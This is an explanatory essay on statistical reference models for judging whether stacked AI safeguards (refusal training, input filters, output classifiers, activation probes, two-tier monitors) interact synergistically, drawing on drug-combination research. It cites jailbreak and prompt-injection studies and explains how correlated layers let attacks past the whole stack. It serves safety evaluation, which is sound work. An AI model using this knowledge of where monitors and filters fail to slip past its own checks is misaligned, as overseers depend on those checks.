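# Choosing a reference model of non-interaction for stacked AI safeguards

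## What a claim of synergy between safeguards compares

Companies that release AI models usually protect each model with several safeguards. Together these safeguards are called a safety stack, and each one is a layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, treats layering as a core principle of risk management and describes growing use of systems that combine a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs.

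Two layers in a stack are called synergistic if they do better together than expected, and antagonistic if they do worse. Both terms are familiar from research on drug combinations, where *Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015) defines them against the effect one would expect from knowing each drug individually. For safeguards, the expected effect comes from a reference model, or null model, which is a rule for calculating what two layers would achieve together if they did not interact. Several reference models are in use, and they give different results. Pharmacologists have argued over them for decades, and epidemiologists have a related argument about whether to compare risks by subtraction or by division.

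### The layers of a stack

Three layers are enough for an introduction. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. An input filter is a separate program that scores a request before the model answers and blocks it if the score is too high. An output classifier does the same for the answer before the user receives it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), a study of how defences combine, uses a finer division into six stages, some of which rewrite the request or revise the answer without blocking anything. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety measures.

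OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, describes a stack of safeguards in commercial use. OpenAI trained the model to refuse disallowed requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It also runs a two-tier monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations on those topics and a slower reasoning model then judges the response and blocks it if it is too risky. For some higher-risk uses, further classifiers track the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and pause the reply while a separate check runs. OpenAI also reviews and bans accounts.

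Most of these layers work in sequence, which complicates measurement. A request that the input filter blocks never reaches the model, and when the model refuses a request, the output classifier has nothing harmful to detect.

### Attack success, false refusals and ablation

The basic measure of a stack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that get a harmful result. Luo and Han point out that this rate is calculated in several ways. One method averages over repeated attempts at the same harmful goal, while another counts the attack on a goal as successful if any attempt works. If an attacker makes five attempts at every goal and exactly one attempt per goal works, the averaged rate is 20% and the any-attempt rate is 100%. So a comparison between versions of a stack means little unless all of them face the same attacks and are scored the same way.

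Attack success can also fall because the defences stop the system from doing harmless work. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested defences for AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material the agents work with. One stack of four defences cut attack success from 13.3% to zero, but the agent completed only 5% of harmless tasks, compared with 80% with no defence. For a chatbot, the corresponding check is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or refuses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports both jailbreak success and refusals for the company's first input and output classifiers. Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4%, and refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38%.

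To learn what each layer contributes, researchers run an ablation study, in which they switch layers on and off and measure again. The evaluation of *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, includes one on 400 harmful prompts. Attack success was 0.25% with the full system and rose to 6.75% and then 16.5% as the researchers progressively removed the input and output checks.

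Counting the requests that each safeguard stops cannot replace this comparison, because later safeguards receive only what earlier ones let through. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a chain of an input filter, the model's own refusals and a selective check on outputs. The chain reduced the share of harmful prompts that got an answer from 73.2% to 2.4%, and the input filter alone stopped 698 of the 720 prompts. That count understates the effect of the model's refusal training, because the model received only the remaining 22 prompts. In the run without the filter, 193 of the same 720 prompts went unanswered.

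### The four measurements

A claim of synergy between two layers needs four attack success rates: with neither layer, with each layer alone, and with both. Foucquier and Guedj give nearly the same minimum for the simpler tests of drug pairs.

Published figures for AI safeguards often omit some of the four measurements, because developers want to know how well the product works and don't ship it with every safeguard switched off. Anthropic's 86% is for refusal training alone, and its 4.4% is for refusal training plus classifiers. The figures for a model without refusal training, with and without classifiers, are missing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement ahead of the model's release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That result covers the refusal layer, so it supplies only one of the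 four measurements.

Progressive removal, as in the *SAFESHIELD* ablation, measures only three of the four attack success rates. If the input check was removed first, the missing rate is the one for the input check alone. Under Bliss independence, one of the reference models below, the pair would be synergistic if the input check alone let through more than about 0.6% of attacks, and antagonistic if it let through less. With 400 prompts, that threshold falls between two and three successful attacks.

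A developer also cannot safely borrow the missing figure from another system. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests whether attackers can mislead AI agents that operate a simulated control room. With other settings held fixed, switching on the same set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. *NRT-Bench* suggests that the guardrails depend on the agents writing in a structured form that a classifier can recognise, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote plain prose.

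No one can switch off refusal training in a finished model, so a developer needs a second version of the model without it. OpenAI, for example, used a "helpful-only" version of Astra to test dangerous capabilities that the released model would refuse to show.

### One set of results and four verdicts

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether two layers, refusal training and an output classifier, show synergy. The developer runs the same 1,000 attacks against four versions of a system. With neither layer, 800 attacks succeed, an attack success rate of 0.80. The rate is 0.40 with refusal training alone, 0.40 with the classifier alone, and 0.15 with both.

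The best single layer, which pharmacologists call the highest single agent, is the least demanding reference. It predicts that the pair will do only as well as its stronger member, which gives a value of 0.40.

Bliss independence multiplies the fractions of attacks that the layers let through. Each layer lets through half, so together they should let through a quarter of the original 0.80, or 0.20.

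The logistic model multiplies the layers' effects on the odds, which are the number of successful attacks per failed one. Each layer alone cuts the odds from 4 (0.80 against 0.20) to two thirds (0.40 against 0.60), a factor of six. Both together should therefore cut them by a factor of 36, to one ninth, which is a success rate of 0.10.

Additivity subtracts. Each layer takes 0.40 off the attack success rate, so the two should take off 0.80 and leave nothing.

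| Reference model | Expected attack success with both layers | Measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.40 | 0.15 | Synergy |
| Bliss independence | 0.20 | 0.15 | Synergy |
| Logistic model | 0.10 | 0.15 | Antagonism |
| Additivity | 0 | 0.15 | Antagonism |

Nobody in this example has made a mistake, and a larger sample would not change the four verdicts. With a million attacks and the same rates, the developer would only be more confident in each one.

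How much the reference models' predictions differ depends on the undefended rate. Bliss independence and the logistic model differ here because that rate is high. If it were 0.08 and each layer alone reduced it to 0.04, Bliss would predict 0.02 for both layers together and the logistic model 0.0196, a difference too small for any realistic test to detect. Additivity would still predict zero, and the best-single-layer reference 0.04.

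Real results show the same split. Luo and Han tested two input filters, PromptGuard and WildGuard, alone and together. PromptGuard cut attack success by 54.0% on average, WildGuard by 79.9%, and the pair by 86.7%. The pair did better than WildGuard alone, so it is synergistic by the best-single-layer reference. Bliss independence would have predicted a cut of about 90.8%, so by that reference the pair is mildly antagonistic. This prediction is rough because the figures are averages over five attacks and two models. Additivity would have required a cut of 133.9%, which is impossible.

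Researchers seldom state which reference they are using. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) concludes that combining defences can "amplify" a single defence. It compares the combinations with the individual methods, so it uses the best-single-layer reference without naming it. Anthropic calls two of its detectors, a probe on the model's activations and an external classifier, "complementary" because each seems to catch things that the other misses. Two such detectors can outperform the better one alone if the system blocks whatever either one flags. But detectors that fail independently also catch things that the other misses, so being complementary in this sense is not enough for synergy under Bliss.

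Researchers tend to come to the logistic model by a different route, through statistical software. Logistic regression is a standard way to analyse yes-or-no outcomes such as "the attack succeeded", and in its usual form the interaction term tests whether the combined effect of two factors on the odds differs from the product of their separate effects. A researcher who uses that term to test for interaction has chosen a reference model, perhaps without meaning to. The choice of analysis can affect whether an interaction is distinguishable from zero. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns features of prompts and not safeguards, reports one interaction in refusal rates in two ways. As a difference in rates, it was 0.113, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.270, which includes zero. In a regression with a logistic link, it was 1.562, with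 an interval from 1.215 to 1.910, which excludes zero. The regression also accounts for repeated measurements, so the change of scale may not explain the whole gap.

### What depends on the verdict

The decision to keep or drop a layer depends on how the stack compares with the best single layer, and on the false refusals and computing costs the layer adds. Anthropic's first classifiers, for example, added 23.7% to computing costs, as well as extra refusals. In the invented example, adding the classifier to refusal training lowers attack success from 0.40 to 0.15, whichever reference model is used, so it would be a mistake to remove a layer because of a finding of antagonism. Under additivity, that finding means only that the two layers together didn't stop every attack.

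A safety case is a structured argument that a system keeps risk below a threshold, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets one out for an AI assistant. Multiplying the failure rates of separately tested layers gives the failure rate of the whole stack only if the layers fail independently, but the shortcut is tempting because testing a whole stack is expensive. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the independence assumption matters. Ten protections that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures coincide perfectly.

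Multiplying is the Bliss assumption, so the check is whether the real stack does at least as well as Bliss predicts. In the invented example it does, and a safety case built on the multiplied figure of 0.20 would err on the side of caution. Evidence from a real stack points the other way. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured seven safeguards separately and then together. In every comparison precise enough to tell, the estimate from single layers was lower than the attack success of the assembled stack. The estimate for false refusals was also too low, at 0.60, when the stack refused 0.83 of the harmless requests, so a developer who had multiplied would have been too optimistic about both. A pair can clearly beat its best single layer and still do worse than Bliss predicts, as PromptGuard and WildGuard seem to.

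The verdict on synergy also bears on how to spend a safeguards budget. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques whose failures differ from those of existing ones, even over techniques that fail less often. OpenAI has applied a similar idea by training Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards. But a developer with a fixed budget could instead spend the price of a second layer on improving the first. Suppose that, in the invented example, the same money would have brought refusal training alone down to 0.12. Then the pair, at 0.15, was the worse purchase, even though it counts as synergistic under Bliss. Loewe additivity, the main rival to Bliss in pharmacology, starts from this kind of exchange between an amount of one ingredient and an equally effective amount of another.

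## Independence as the reference: the Bliss model

Bliss independence comes from research on insecticides. Bliss (1939), in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*, sorted mixtures of poisons into three types. In the first, the poisons "act independently and diversely", each killing in its own way. In the second, they act independently but similarly, so a suitable amount of one can replace some of the other without changing the mixture's toxicity. The third type is synergism, where the mixture is more toxic than expected from tests of each poison alone. The reference model now named after Bliss is a special case of the first type.

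### What Bliss assumed

"Independently" describes how the poisons work. An insect that survives one poison may still be more likely to survive the other, for example because it is generally hardy. To predict the toxicity of a mixture, Bliss therefore needed the toxicity of each poison alone and the "association of susceptibilities", a coefficient between 0 and 1. Bliss thought that experimenters could measure this coefficient and that it should stay the same whatever the proportions of the mixture. The mixture is less toxic when the coefficient is high, because the two poisons then tend to kill the same insects.

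Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, a textbook on toxicity tests, gives the formula. If the stronger poison alone kills a share P1 of the insects and the weaker one a share P2, the mixture should kill

P1 + P2(1 − P1)(1 − r),

where r is Bliss's coefficient. ATSDR's *Background Information on the Assessment of Additivity and Interactions*, guidance from the US agency for toxic substances, works through a case in which one chemical affects 17% of a population and another 8%. With r = 0 the mixture affects 23.6%, and with r = 1 it affects 17%, the same as the stronger chemical alone.

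For safeguards, r = 0 gives Bliss independence and r = 1 gives the best single layer. The prediction changes linearly between them, so these two reference models from the table above are the endpoints of one formula from 1939. The combined result for PromptGuard and WildGuard, the two input filters that Luo and Han tested, falls between the two predictions, at r ≈ 0.37.

Finney knew of no evidence that r in the formula described any real biological situation, and of no clear experimental demonstration even of the simplest case, r = 0. Yet that case became standard. *Drug Combinations* (2019), a review of mathematical models, presents it as the well-known form of Bliss's rule. So a stack can fall short of what people now call Bliss independence even though its layers act independently in the sense Bliss meant in 1939. This happens when the same attacks tend to get past both layers.

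### Blocked fractions and fractions let through

Suppose that one layer alone blocks a fraction a of attacks, and another alone blocks a fraction b. The first layer leaves 1 − a. If the second blocks the same share of these remaining attacks as it would of the full set, it removes a further b(1 − a). The fraction blocked by the pair is then

E = a + b(1 − a) = a + b − ab.

The term ab is the share of attacks that each layer would have stopped on its own. We subtract it because a + b counts these attacks twice, and an attack can only fail once. *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* (Demidenko and Miller, 2019) makes the same point about cells, which can only die once.

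The formula is easier to use and remember when written for the fraction let through, 1 − E = (1 − a)(1 − b). *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* (2014), a review of antiviral treatment, gives the example of two drugs that inhibit a virus by 50% and 60%. They miss 0.5 and 0.4 of their targets, so together they should miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and inhibit the virus by 80%.

### When some attacks fail without any safeguard

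In the invented example of refusal training and an output classifier, 200 of the 1,000 attacks fail even with both layers switched off, perhaps because the model misunderstands the request or does not know the answer. These failures should not be credited to either layer.

Toxicologists have the same problem with insects that die untreated. They usually correct for this with Abbott's formula, named after a 1925 paper, although Finney points out that Tattersfield and Morris used it the year before. If a share C of insects die without poison and a share P′ die with it, the poison kills (P′ − C)/(1 − C) of the insects that would otherwise have survived. With refusal training alone, 0.60 of the attacks fail, and with no layer, 0.20 fail, so refusal training blocks (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or half, of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

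Attack success rates give the same answer with less effort. Write p00 for the rate with neither layer, p10 with the first layer only, p01 with the second only, and p11 with both. The first layer lets through p10/p00 of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the second lets through p01/p00. Bliss independence multiplies these two fractions, and multiplying again by p00 turns the result back into an attack success rate:

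predicted p11 = p00 × (p10/p00) × (p01/p00) = p10 × p01 / p00.

For the example, this is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.20.

A common mistake is to leave out the division and multiply 0.40 by 0.40, which gives 0.16. That would be right if every attack worked on the undefended model, but here it credits each layer with stopping the 200 attacks that fail anyway. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* (2015) correctly uses the same multiplication to predict 16% tumour growth for two drugs that each reduce it to 40%, because each 40% is already relative to an untreated tumour. The equivalent figure for each layer of the stack is 50%.

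The uncorrected product is always too low, by a factor equal to the undefended rate. In the example this doesn't change the conclusion, because the measured 0.15 is below both 0.16 and 0.20. Had the pair measured 0.18, the mistake would have made synergy look like antagonism. The error grows as the undefended model gets harder to attack. If p00 is 0.10 and each layer alone brings it down to 0.05, the correct prediction is 0.025, but the uncorrected product is 0.0025, which would understate the expected risk in a safety case tenfold.

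Demidenko and Miller derive the correction from conditional probability, which requires the two layers to be independent only on attacks that would succeed against the undefended model. How the layers treat weaker attacks doesn't affect the result, as long as neither layer turns a failing attack into a successful one. This condition can fail. In *NRT-Bench*, switching on the guardrails raised attack success for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the guardrails would have to let through more than 100% of attacks, which makes no sense for a filter.

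### The same rule as a ratio of risks

Epidemiologists know this prediction as the absence of interaction on the multiplicative scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (2023), a paper on trials that test two treatments at once, measures interaction on that scale as

(p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01).

A ratio of 1 means no interaction. Setting the ratio to 1 and solving for p11 gives the Bliss prediction. In the example, the ratio is 0.15 × 0.80 / (0.40 × 0.40) = 0.75, so attacks succeed 75% as often as Bliss predicts. The trial paper calls a ratio below 1 a negative interaction, but for a safety stack it is synergy, because the event counted is a successful attack.

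The equivalence holds only if the developer counts successful attacks. In the example, the attacks' failure rate is 0.20 with neither layer and 0.60 with each layer alone. Multiplying risk ratios for failure would predict a failure rate of 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.20 = 1.8 with both layers, which is impossible.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2018) relates the different scales to different regression models. Log-linear regression matches Bliss. It models the logarithm of the attack success rate as the sum of a baseline, a term for each layer, and an interaction term for the pair. The interaction term is zero if the layers are independent. In the example, it is the natural logarithm of 0.75, or −0.29.

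*Assessing hemorrhagic risks in combination therapy* (2025), a study of bleeding in cancer patients, describes a test of this interaction term but lists logistic regression as one way to run it. Logistic regression would test the logistic model instead of Bliss. In the invented example, the logistic interaction term is +0.46, so a developer who relied on it would report antagonism where the log-linear model gives synergy.

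### Two layers judging the same inputs

If a developer runs two layers separately on the same attacks and keeps the result for each attack, correlation no longer has to be a guess. Let p1 and p2 be the shares that each layer lets through. The share that gets past both is

p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two layers' results, where a result is 1 if the layer lets the attack through and 0 if it blocks it. The covariance of the two results is the share of attacks that get past both layers minus p1p2, and the square root is the product of the results' standard deviations. Correlation is covariance divided by that product, so the formula is the definition of ρ rearranged and holds for any two layers, however they work.

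Among the 800 attacks that beat the undefended model in the example, each layer lets through half, so p1 = p2 = 0.5. With ρ = 0, the share that gets past both is 0.25, and multiplying by 0.80 gives the Bliss prediction of 0.20. With ρ = 0.4, the share is 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.35, and the predicted attack success rate rises to 0.28. The measured rate of 0.15 corresponds to a ρ of −0.25. If neither layer changed what the other received or did, this would mean that each layer caught attacks that got past the other at a higher rate than average.

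Correlation matters more when the layers are strong. Two layers that each let through 5% of attacks would together let through 0.25% if they were uncorrelated. With ρ = 0.4 they would let through 2.15%, more than eight times as much. In the example, where each layer lets through half, the same correlation raises attack success by only 40%, from 25% to 35%. Developers are most tempted to multiply failure rates when each rate is small, which is when ignoring correlation causes the largest relative error. The correlation in real stacks has to be measured, and attacks that are hard for every layer to stop increase it.

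Bliss's r and the correlation ρ are equal when both layers are equally strong, but otherwise they differ. If one layer lets through 50% of attacks and the other 10%, at most 10% can get past both, and at that limit r is 1 but ρ is only a third. A developer who used a ρ of 0.3 as r in Bliss's formula would predict that 6.5% of attacks get past both layers, when the true figure is 9.5%.

*Modeling combination therapies in patient cohorts and cell cultures* (2024), which models how long patients survive on two drugs, warns that uncorrelated results can still depend on each other. This is true of survival times, but when each result can only be yes or no, zero correlation implies independence, as the formula shows.

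### Vetoes, fixed settings and longer stacks

Multiplying the fractions of attacks that each layer lets through makes sense when every layer can block an attack on its own, so an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. The antiviral review describes drugs that act at different stages of a virus's replication, where the second drug stops what the first missed. An input filter followed by an output classifier works in much the same way. The prediction is the same whichever layer comes first, because order doesn't matter in multiplication.

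In the stack, the second layer faces only the attacks that get past the first. Bliss independence assumes that it blocks the same share of these as it blocks when used alone. In the example, refusal training lets 400 attacks through. The classifier alone lets through half of the attacks that beat the undefended model, so under Bliss independence it would let through 200 of these 400, but it actually lets through 150.

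Some combined safeguards don't let each part block a response on its own. OpenAI's two-tier monitor for GPT-6 Astra blocks a response only if both tiers flag it, so if the tiers are independent, the fractions of attacks they catch multiply. Two tiers that would each catch half of the attacks would together catch a quarter. The simplest approach is to count such a monitor as one layer and measure it as a whole.

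Stacking layers that can each veto a request also blocks more harmless requests. If two independent layers each refuse 10% of them, the pair refuses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

Researchers can also calculate the Bliss prediction without first plotting how each drug's effect changes with dose, which the 2015 review of drug combinations counts as a practical advantage. For safeguards this is sometimes a necessity, because a developer usually has one version of a model with refusal training, perhaps one without, and nothing in between. However, the result applies only to the settings tested. Demidenko and Miller note that two drugs may be synergistic at one pair of doses but not across the whole range. Similarly, a result for one classifier threshold may not hold at another. Defenders of Loewe additivity object more fundamentally that Bliss can find synergy between a drug and itself.

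For three or more layers, the developer divides each layer's attack success rate by the undefended rate, then multiplies the results together and by the undefended rate. Suppose the example adds an input filter that alone reduces attack success to 0.20. The filter lets through a quarter of the attacks that would have worked, so the prediction for all three layers is 0.80 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05. The uncorrected product of the three rates is 0.032. Each extra layer makes the uncorrected product too low by another factor of 0.80.

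For three layers, the formula for the fraction blocked is a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc, and the last sign is easy to get wrong. Foucquier and Guedj originally printed a general formula that subtracted every product, then published a *Corrigendum* (2019) with alternating signs. If each layer blocks half of the attacks, the original formula gives 62.5% blocked and the corrected one gives 87.5%. Multiplying the fractions let through, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, avoids this sign error.

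Correlation is also harder to handle in longer stacks. ATSDR reports that the idea of correlated tolerances works well only for two chemicals. One reason is that correlations between pairs of layers don't determine how many attacks get past three. If three layers each let through half of the attacks and every pair is uncorrelated, the share that gets past all three could still be anything from zero to a quarter, depending on how much the third layer's misses overlap with the attacks that got past both of the others.

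*Drug Combinations* nevertheless describes a way to predict the effect of larger combinations from pairs. It multiplies the measured fractions let through by every pair and, for three layers, takes the square root, because each layer appears in two pairs. Researchers checked the method on mixtures of six cancer drugs in two cell lines. Six safeguards form 15 pairs but have 64 possible on-off configurations, so the method could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. But it works only at the doses used for the pairs, and it doesn't guarantee that three layers will behave as their pairs suggest.

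### Testing for a departure from independence

A measured rate will rarely equal the Bliss prediction, so a developer needs to know whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Mather developed a test for yes-or-no outcomes in *The Design and Significance of Synergic Action Tests* (1940), using data from Henderson and Gorer, who had infected mice with a lethal dose of bacteria and given them one or two of three treatments. Only one of more than 300 untreated mice survived, and the experimenters suspected that it had missed its injection. Mather did not need to correct for the baseline because the untreated death rate was so close to 1.

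Mather's measure was the death rate with both treatments divided by the product of the two single-treatment death rates. With the drug sulphapyridine alone, 53 of 60 mice died, and with an antitoxin alone, 82 of 89 died. Independence predicted about 72 deaths among the 89 mice that received both, but 10 died. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far results lie from a prediction relative to chance variation, was about 130, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. For the antitoxin combined with an antibacterial serum, independence predicted about 75 deaths among 90 mice. 76 died, and the chi-square was 0.07.

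Before running the test, Mather removed one of the six experiments because only 13 of its mice had survived, about half as many as expected for the treatments they received. Pooling dissimilar batches makes results vary more than the test allows for, and if a developer merged attack sets of very different difficulty, the same would happen.

Testing a safety stack for independence usually requires the undefended rate as well, so the quantity to test is the ratio (p11 × p00)/(p10 × p01). The four rates contribute separately to the variance of its logarithm. If each rate p comes from its own sample of n attacks, it contributes approximately (1 − p)/(np). With 1,000 attacks per configuration, the contributions in the example are 0.00025 for the undefended model, 0.0015 for each layer alone, and 0.0057 for the pair, which contributes most because it has the fewest successful attacks. The log ratio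 therefore has a standard error of 0.094, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio from 0.62 to 0.90. This excludes 1, so the synergy is unlikely to be chance. With 100 attacks per configuration and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.42 to 1.35 and would not rule out chance.

This calculation treats the four samples as separate, but in the example the same 1,000 attacks go to all four versions, so the four results for any one attack are linked. A simple remedy is to draw 1,000 attacks at random from the set, with repeats allowed, keep each attack's four results together, and recalculate the ratio. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the ratio varies. If no attack gets past the full stack, the logarithm is undefined. Mather's formula still gives a value because it takes the variance from the single-treatment results, though it would need to be extended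 to include the undefended rate.

Demidenko and Miller offer a t-test for experiments that repeat each configuration several times, which would suit a developer who runs a whole attack set more than once. They take the logarithm of the surviving fraction in each repeat, then test whether the average logs for the two single treatments add up to the average for the pair plus the average for the controls. In one of their examples, which tested two drugs on breast cancer cells with three repeats per group, the p-value was 0.129 even though predicted survival was 1.65 times observed survival, which looks like strong synergy.

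A result like this is weak evidence of synergy and no evidence that the drugs are independent. A safety case that multiplies failure rates needs more than a test that fails to reject Bliss. The upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio should be no higher than 1, as in the example with 1,000 attacks.

A good fit to Bliss also doesn't show how two agents work. De March (1985), in *Models for the Joint Effects of Toxicants in Aqueous Mixtures*, exposed small freshwater crustaceans to pairs of toxic ions in 18 experiments. In 15 of them, independent action with r = 0 and similar action both described the deaths well. Similar action is Bliss's second type, in which one poison can replace an equivalent amount of the other.

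## Equal cost as the reference: the Loewe model

Loewe additivity uses similar action to define non-interaction. Two agents do not interact if an amount of one can always replace an equally effective amount of the other. The idea comes from S. Loewe, a pharmacologist whose institute in Tartu, Estonia, tested medicines for the state in the 1920s. Many of these medicines mixed a sleeping drug with a painkiller, and Loewe complained that advertisers claimed special powers for such mixtures on little evidence. Loewe and Muischnek (1926) began this work in *Über Kombinationswirkungen*, and Loewe (1927) explained it to clinicians in *Die Mischarznei*.

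### Red pills and green pills

Loewe imagined one drug made with either a red or a green coating. A patient who takes some of each has taken a larger dose of the same drug. Pharmacologists now call this a sham combination or, as in *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, a sham mixture. A drug cannot interact with itself, so a reference model passes this test only if it shows neither synergy nor antagonism.

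Now suppose that the pills contain two different drugs. Drug A alone produces some chosen effect at a dose DA, and drug B alone produces the same effect at a dose DB. A mixture contains dA of the first and dB of the second. Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes (2018), in *Additive Dose Response Models*, explain how to get from the sham combination to a formula. The mixture contains a share dB/DB of the amount of B that would do the whole job, and the same share of DA should be just as effective. Swapping it in gives a total of dA + DA × (dB/DB) of drug A, which produces the chosen effect if it equals DA. Dividing by DA gives Loewe's rule:

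dA/DA + dB/DB = 1.

On a chart with the dose of A on one axis and the dose of B on the other, the mixtures that satisfy this rule form a straight line from DA to DB. Loewe called a line through mixtures of equal effect an isobole. If smaller doses are enough to produce the effect, the measured isobole curves towards the origin, which means synergy. If it takes larger doses, the isobole curves away from the origin, which means antagonism.

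The combination index is the left-hand side of the rule, calculated for a mixture observed to produce the effect. As Foucquier and Guedj explain, an index below 1 means synergy and an index above 1 means antagonism. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* gives an example in which 4 units of drug A have the same effect as 5 units of drug B, or as 1 unit of A together with 2 of B. The index is 1/4 + 2/5 = 0.65, so the pair is synergistic.

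Foucquier and Guedj also give a numerical example of a sham combination. Their drug has an effect of 25% at a dose of 4 and 91% at a dose of 8. Two portions of 4 make a dose of 8, so the index is 4/8 + 4/8 = 1, as it should be. Under Bliss independence, the predicted effect would be only about 44%, so the drug would appear to be synergistic with itself. This is a standard argument for preferring Loewe.

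With three or more agents, the rule has one term per agent. According to *Mathematical Properties of Incremental Effect Additivity and Other Synergy Theories* (2021), the rule also holds for mixtures of mixtures. A developer could therefore treat two existing layers, kept in a fixed proportion, as a single agent when testing a third.

### What the rule requires

Loewe's rule needs more data than the four measurements Bliss independence requires. It needs a dose-response curve for each agent, because the only way to find DA and DB is to test each agent alone at different doses. Foucquier and Guedj cite a warning that experiments with fewer than three doses of any drug are unlikely to demonstrate synergy. Loewe wanted at least 50 to 100 separate experiments on each animal species for a rough picture of one combination.

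Both agents must also be able to reach the chosen effect on their own. As *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* notes, the model has no prediction for effects that only one of them can reach. This could easily happen with safeguards. Suppose the target for attack success is 0.10, but refusal training never brings it below 0.30, however much the developer does. One workaround, which Lederer and colleagues describe, is to treat the dose of refusal training needed to reach the target alone as infinite. The term for refusal training is then zero, and the index is dB/DB for the other layer. Any reduction in that layer's dose would count as synergy, no matter how much refusal training it took.

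The Loewe model also restricts the shapes of the curves. The derivation above converted B into A, but it could have converted A into B instead. Lederer and colleagues prove that the two conversions always agree only if equivalent doses keep the same proportion at every level of effect. If 1 mg of B matches 2 mg of A for a small effect, 10 mg of B must match 20 mg of A for a large one. For the S-shaped curves common in pharmacology, both curves must therefore be equally steep, a condition that *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models for Assessing Drug Synergy in Glioblastoma* also states. Lederer and colleagues checked two collections of drug pairs that other researchers had classed as non-interacting, and most pairs violated the requirement.

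If the proportion changes, the line of no interaction may be curved. *Searching for Synergism Among Combinations of Drugs of Abuse* (2012) reports that Loewe accepted this, and that Berenbaum later rejected it using a sham combination of a drug and a diluted version of itself. But a drug and its dilution keep the same proportion at every level of effect, so their isobole must be straight, and the example doesn't show that isoboles are straight when the proportion changes. A developer whose two layers have differently shaped curves should therefore be wary of treating an index only slightly below 1 as evidence of synergy.

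### What counts as a dose of a safeguard

Safeguards don't come in milligrams, so a developer who wants to use Loewe's rule first has to decide what to count.

For a classifier, the best candidate for the dose is the false refusal rate at its threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests to misuse Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks. A probe scores each prompt, and the system can intervene if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. Measuring the dose in false refusals puts classifiers with different scoring scales on the same axis. It also makes the curve easy to obtain, because the developer can score a set of attacks and a set of harmless requests once, then try every threshold on the stored scores.

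Some classifiers have no such curve. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 with its usual output of "safe" or "unsafe". The classifier flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. With only one setting, there is no way to find the dose that would reach a different target.

The unit of dose also has to be chosen carefully. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds by counting false flags per session, because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, independently of one another, it will interrupt about 9.5% of sessions that are 100 messages long. Each monitor in that study also has separate thresholds for users' requests and for the model's assistance, so its dose is a pair of numbers.

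The dose could also be the number of votes from a judge, a language model that rates each reply as harmful or harmless. More votes make a larger dose if one vote of "harmful" is enough to block a reply and the judge's answers vary from run to run. For refusal training, the dose could be the number of training examples, but then each point on the curve requires training a new version of the model.

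Compute is the easiest dose to add up. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the overhead of four defences of an AI agent's memory when nobody is attacking it. One defence increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by 1.5%, another by 3.0%, and the other two added none. All four together added 4.5%.

Kramár and colleagues vary compute differently. Their probe decides the clear cases alone and passes the uncertain ones to a full language model, so widening the uncertain range increases the dose of the language model. One such combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. It also did better than the probe alone. Loewe's rule gives no prediction at that error rate because neither part reached it alone.

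### Two copies of one classifier

Combining a classifier with itself can mean either lowering its threshold or adding a second copy. Suppose that every attack succeeds against an undefended model, and that classifier B reduces attack success to 0.25 when its threshold permits 0.5% false refusals and to 0.10 when it permits 1.0%. Lowering the threshold from the first setting to the second is like taking another pill. But if B is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same verdict on the same input, adding a second copy at the first setting leaves attack success at 0.25, because both copies block the same requests.

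This kind of repetition occurred in Bhowmik's study. One defence used a language model to judge whether each message in a conversation was suspicious, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from the model's answers. The defence blocked the same three harmless messages in all three runs.

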